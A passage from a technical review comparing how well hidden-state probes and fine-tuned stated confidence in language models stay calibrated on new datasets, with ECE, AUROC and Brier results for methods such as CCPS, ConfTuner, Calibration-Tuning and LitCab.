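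Questions that the models could almost never answer made up 56% of the new questions but accounted for 92% of the Brier improvement from using the probe's order. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to reproduce a probe score because the score depends on the model's own hidden state, whereas the model has to memorise some of the variation in measured accuracy question by question. Their models fitted the probe-ordered labels more closely, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

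ConfTuner, another baseline, gets this result without a probe. It fine-tunes the model so that its final stated confidence has a low Brier score on graded answers. On the same new datasets it had an ECE of 0.125, with a better AUROC (0.815) and Brier score (0.136) than either model trained on probe scores. Its AUROC was also higher than that of the original model's probe (0.795), although the two scored different sets of answers. Suitable training can apparently bring much of the information the probe uses into the stated confidence. However, the ConfTuner figures come from one run, and its final confidence often differed from the confidence given in its reasoning. In 28% of the responses that gave both, they differed by more than 20 points.

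On MATH-500, the model fine-tuned on probe scores was better calibrated than the probe itself, with an ECE of 0.053 against 0.398, although it had trained only on TriviaQA answers. Its stated confidences had an AUROC of 0.872. A model fine-tuned with its original stated confidence also had a fairly low ECE on MATH-500, 0.081, but its AUROC was only 0.718.

### Training on a mixture of datasets

Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained their methods on sixteen question-answering datasets instead of one. The mixture includes science exams, common-sense questions, reading comprehension and some mathematics, and has about 18,600 answers from each model. They then tested on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, using four instruction-tuned models that gave multiple-choice answers as a single letter. To test on an open-ended version of MMLU, they trained on an open-ended version of the mixture.

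The main results compare CCPS, which measures how the output changes when the last hidden state is perturbed, with Calibration-Tuning and LitCab. Averaged over the four models, they are:

| Test | CCPS: ECE | Calibration-Tuning: ECE | LitCab: ECE | CCPS: AUROC | Calibration-Tuning: AUROC | LitCab: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
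| MMLU, open-ended | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

MMLU is a new dataset, but the base rate barely changes, since each model's accuracy is within four points of its accuracy on the training mixture. MMLU-Pro is the stronger test because accuracy falls much further. Llama-3.1-8B drops from 67.8% on the mixture to 34.4%, and the other three models lose 27 to 30 points. Given the skill of CCPS on MMLU, the base-rate formula predicts average overconfidence of roughly 0.2 on MMLU-Pro. The observed ECE is between 0.042 and 0.046 for all four models, so the CCPS score must fall on harder questions by itself, as the TriviaQA probe's score does.

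The small remaining errors are hard to interpret because the figures are averages over subjects. An MMLU subject has 246 questions on average. With that many answers, even perfectly calibrated scores spread evenly over ten bins would have an expected ECE of about 0.06. MMLU-Pro has fewer, larger subjects, so the equivalent figure is about 0.03. That could explain why CCPS looks slightly better calibrated on the harder benchmark.

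The weak results of the other two methods, Calibration-Tuning and LitCab, are less informative. For Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU, Calibration-Tuning has an AUROC of 0.516 and an ECE of 0.452. Accuracy on MMLU is almost the same as in training, so the fit probably failed. Two of the LitCab results on MMLU can't be right as printed. Its ECE and Brier score are 0.456 and 0.200 for Qwen2.5-14B, and 0.432 and 0.159 for Qwen2.5-32B. A Brier score can't be smaller than the square of the ECE, which is 0.208 for the 14B model and 0.187 for the 32B model. Either one number in each pair is wrong or the two metrics were computed from different confidence scores.

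The experiment also provides little evidence about output scores, because it lacks a recalibrated logit margin as a baseline. The change in accuracy on MMLU-Pro would affect that baseline just as much, unless the margins also shrink on harder questions, which they may well do.

### News forecasts and competition mathematics

Sarfati and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model on questions from news sources that were absent from its training data. Their covariance probe and the model's stated confidence had these ECEs, neither with recalibration:

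| Questions | Probe | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test set | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 |

The probe still outperformed stated confidence on both new sources, but by less than on the standard test set, and its error on Al Jazeera was three times its error on the standard set. On the standard set, the probe and stated confidence ranked answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, so recalibration would probably have removed the whole difference there. It is unknown whether a mapping fitted on the standard questions would also have improved stated confidence on the new sources.

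A second experiment included the recalibrated baseline, and the results were mixed. Sarfati and colleagues trained linear probes on MATH problems and tested them on 145 problems from AIME and the AMC, another school competition, with four answers to each. They compared the probes with the best output score for each metric:

| Model | Probe: AUROC | Best output score | Probe: ECE | Best output score |
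|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

For the ordinary model, the best-calibrated output score was token probability after isotonic regression, and the probe did much better. The second model had been trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded good stated confidence. After isotonic regression, its stated scores had a slightly lower ECE than the probe. The paper reports a difference of 0.040, with an interval from 0.009 to 0.074, but the two ECEs in its table differ by only 0.018. Whichever difference is correct, the probe no longer had a calibration advantage, though it still ranked answers better.

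This result fits with ConfTuner's. On new data, the probe's calibration lead is largest over stated confidence from models that haven't been trained to state their confidence. With suitable training, a model's stated confidence can be as well calibrated as the probe.

### Why some probes transfer and others don't

Kapoor and colleagues (2024), the developers of Calibration-Tuning, however, found that probes on a frozen model generalised poorly, and they trained a separate model to predict correctness instead. Their study, which Xi and colleagues cite, compared probes with stated confidence in models that don't reason before answering.

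**Size of the change in accuracy.** This explains the errors of recalibrated stated confidence fairly well. Its ECE was 0.245 when accuracy fell by 29 points, 0.267 when it fell by 46 and 0.310 when it fell by 66. It doesn't explain the errors of the linear probes for Qwen3-14B:

| Trained on | Tested on | Change in accuracy | ECE on new questions from the training dataset | ECE on the new dataset |
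|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | EntityQuestions | −46 points | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| TriviaQA | NQ-open | −29 points | 0.014 | 0.074 |
| TriviaQA | SimpleQA-Verified | −66 points | 0.014 | 0.089 |
| MMLU | MMLU-Pro | −3 points | 0.030 | 0.089 |
| TriviaQA | MATH-500 | +21 points | 0.014 | 0.398 |

A fall of 66 points and a fall of 3 points came with the same ECE, and the largest error came with a moderate rise. The similarity of the questions seems to matter more than these changes. EntityQuestions, which had the lowest error, contains simple factual questions about people and places, much like TriviaQA.

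Internal-state methods fail most clearly when they are trained on factual recall and tested on mathematics, or the reverse. Kadavath and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2022 with an output they added to the model and trained on trivia. Probes can work on mathematics, since those trained on MATH ranked AIME and AMC answers very well. The failure comes from using weights fitted on one kind of question to set the confidence scale for another.

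Training a probe on several datasets should discourage it from relying on features specific to one, and the CCPS results are consistent with this. But a mixture can't be necessary for transfer, because the probe trained only on TriviaQA transferred to three other factual datasets. CCPS also differs from an ordinary probe in that its classifier receives 75 summaries of the output and its stability, which leave less room to memorise topics than the thousands of values in a hidden state. Separating the effect of the training data from that of the inputs would require training the same kind of probe twice, once on a single dataset and once on a mixture of the same size.

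Xi and colleagues found that probes near the output layers did worse on new datasets than probes in the middle of the model. Of the seven token positions they tried, only the last token before the answer was close to the best for both models in every setting. They also used a strong penalty on large weights for Qwen3-14B. A study that used the last layer by default, or trained for too long, could get good results in-domain and poor ones on other datasets. For example, Xu and colleagues' whole-model estimator got worse on other datasets when it was trained too much.

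Even a change in sampling temperature can worsen a probe's calibration. A Ministral-3-8B probe trained on answers sampled at a temperature of 0.6 had an average ECE of 0.100 on answers sampled at 1.5, compared with 0.054 for a probe chosen for that temperature. For Qwen3-14B, the same change made no real difference.

When a model reasons for several paragraphs before answering, its hidden state afterwards may show more clearly whether it found the fact. Kapoor and colleagues' models answered without this reasoning. However, so did the models that Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested, and CCPS still transferred well, so not every internal-state method needs reasoning to transfer.

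Researchers could draw opposite conclusions about how well the TriviaQA probe generalises to SimpleQA-Verified, depending on what they compare it with. The probe generalises poorly if the standard is its own ECE on TriviaQA, which is six times lower, or the Brier score of a constant prediction, which is better than the probe's. It generalises well compared with the available alternative, isotonic stated confidence, whose ECE of 0.310 on the same questions is more than three times the probe's.
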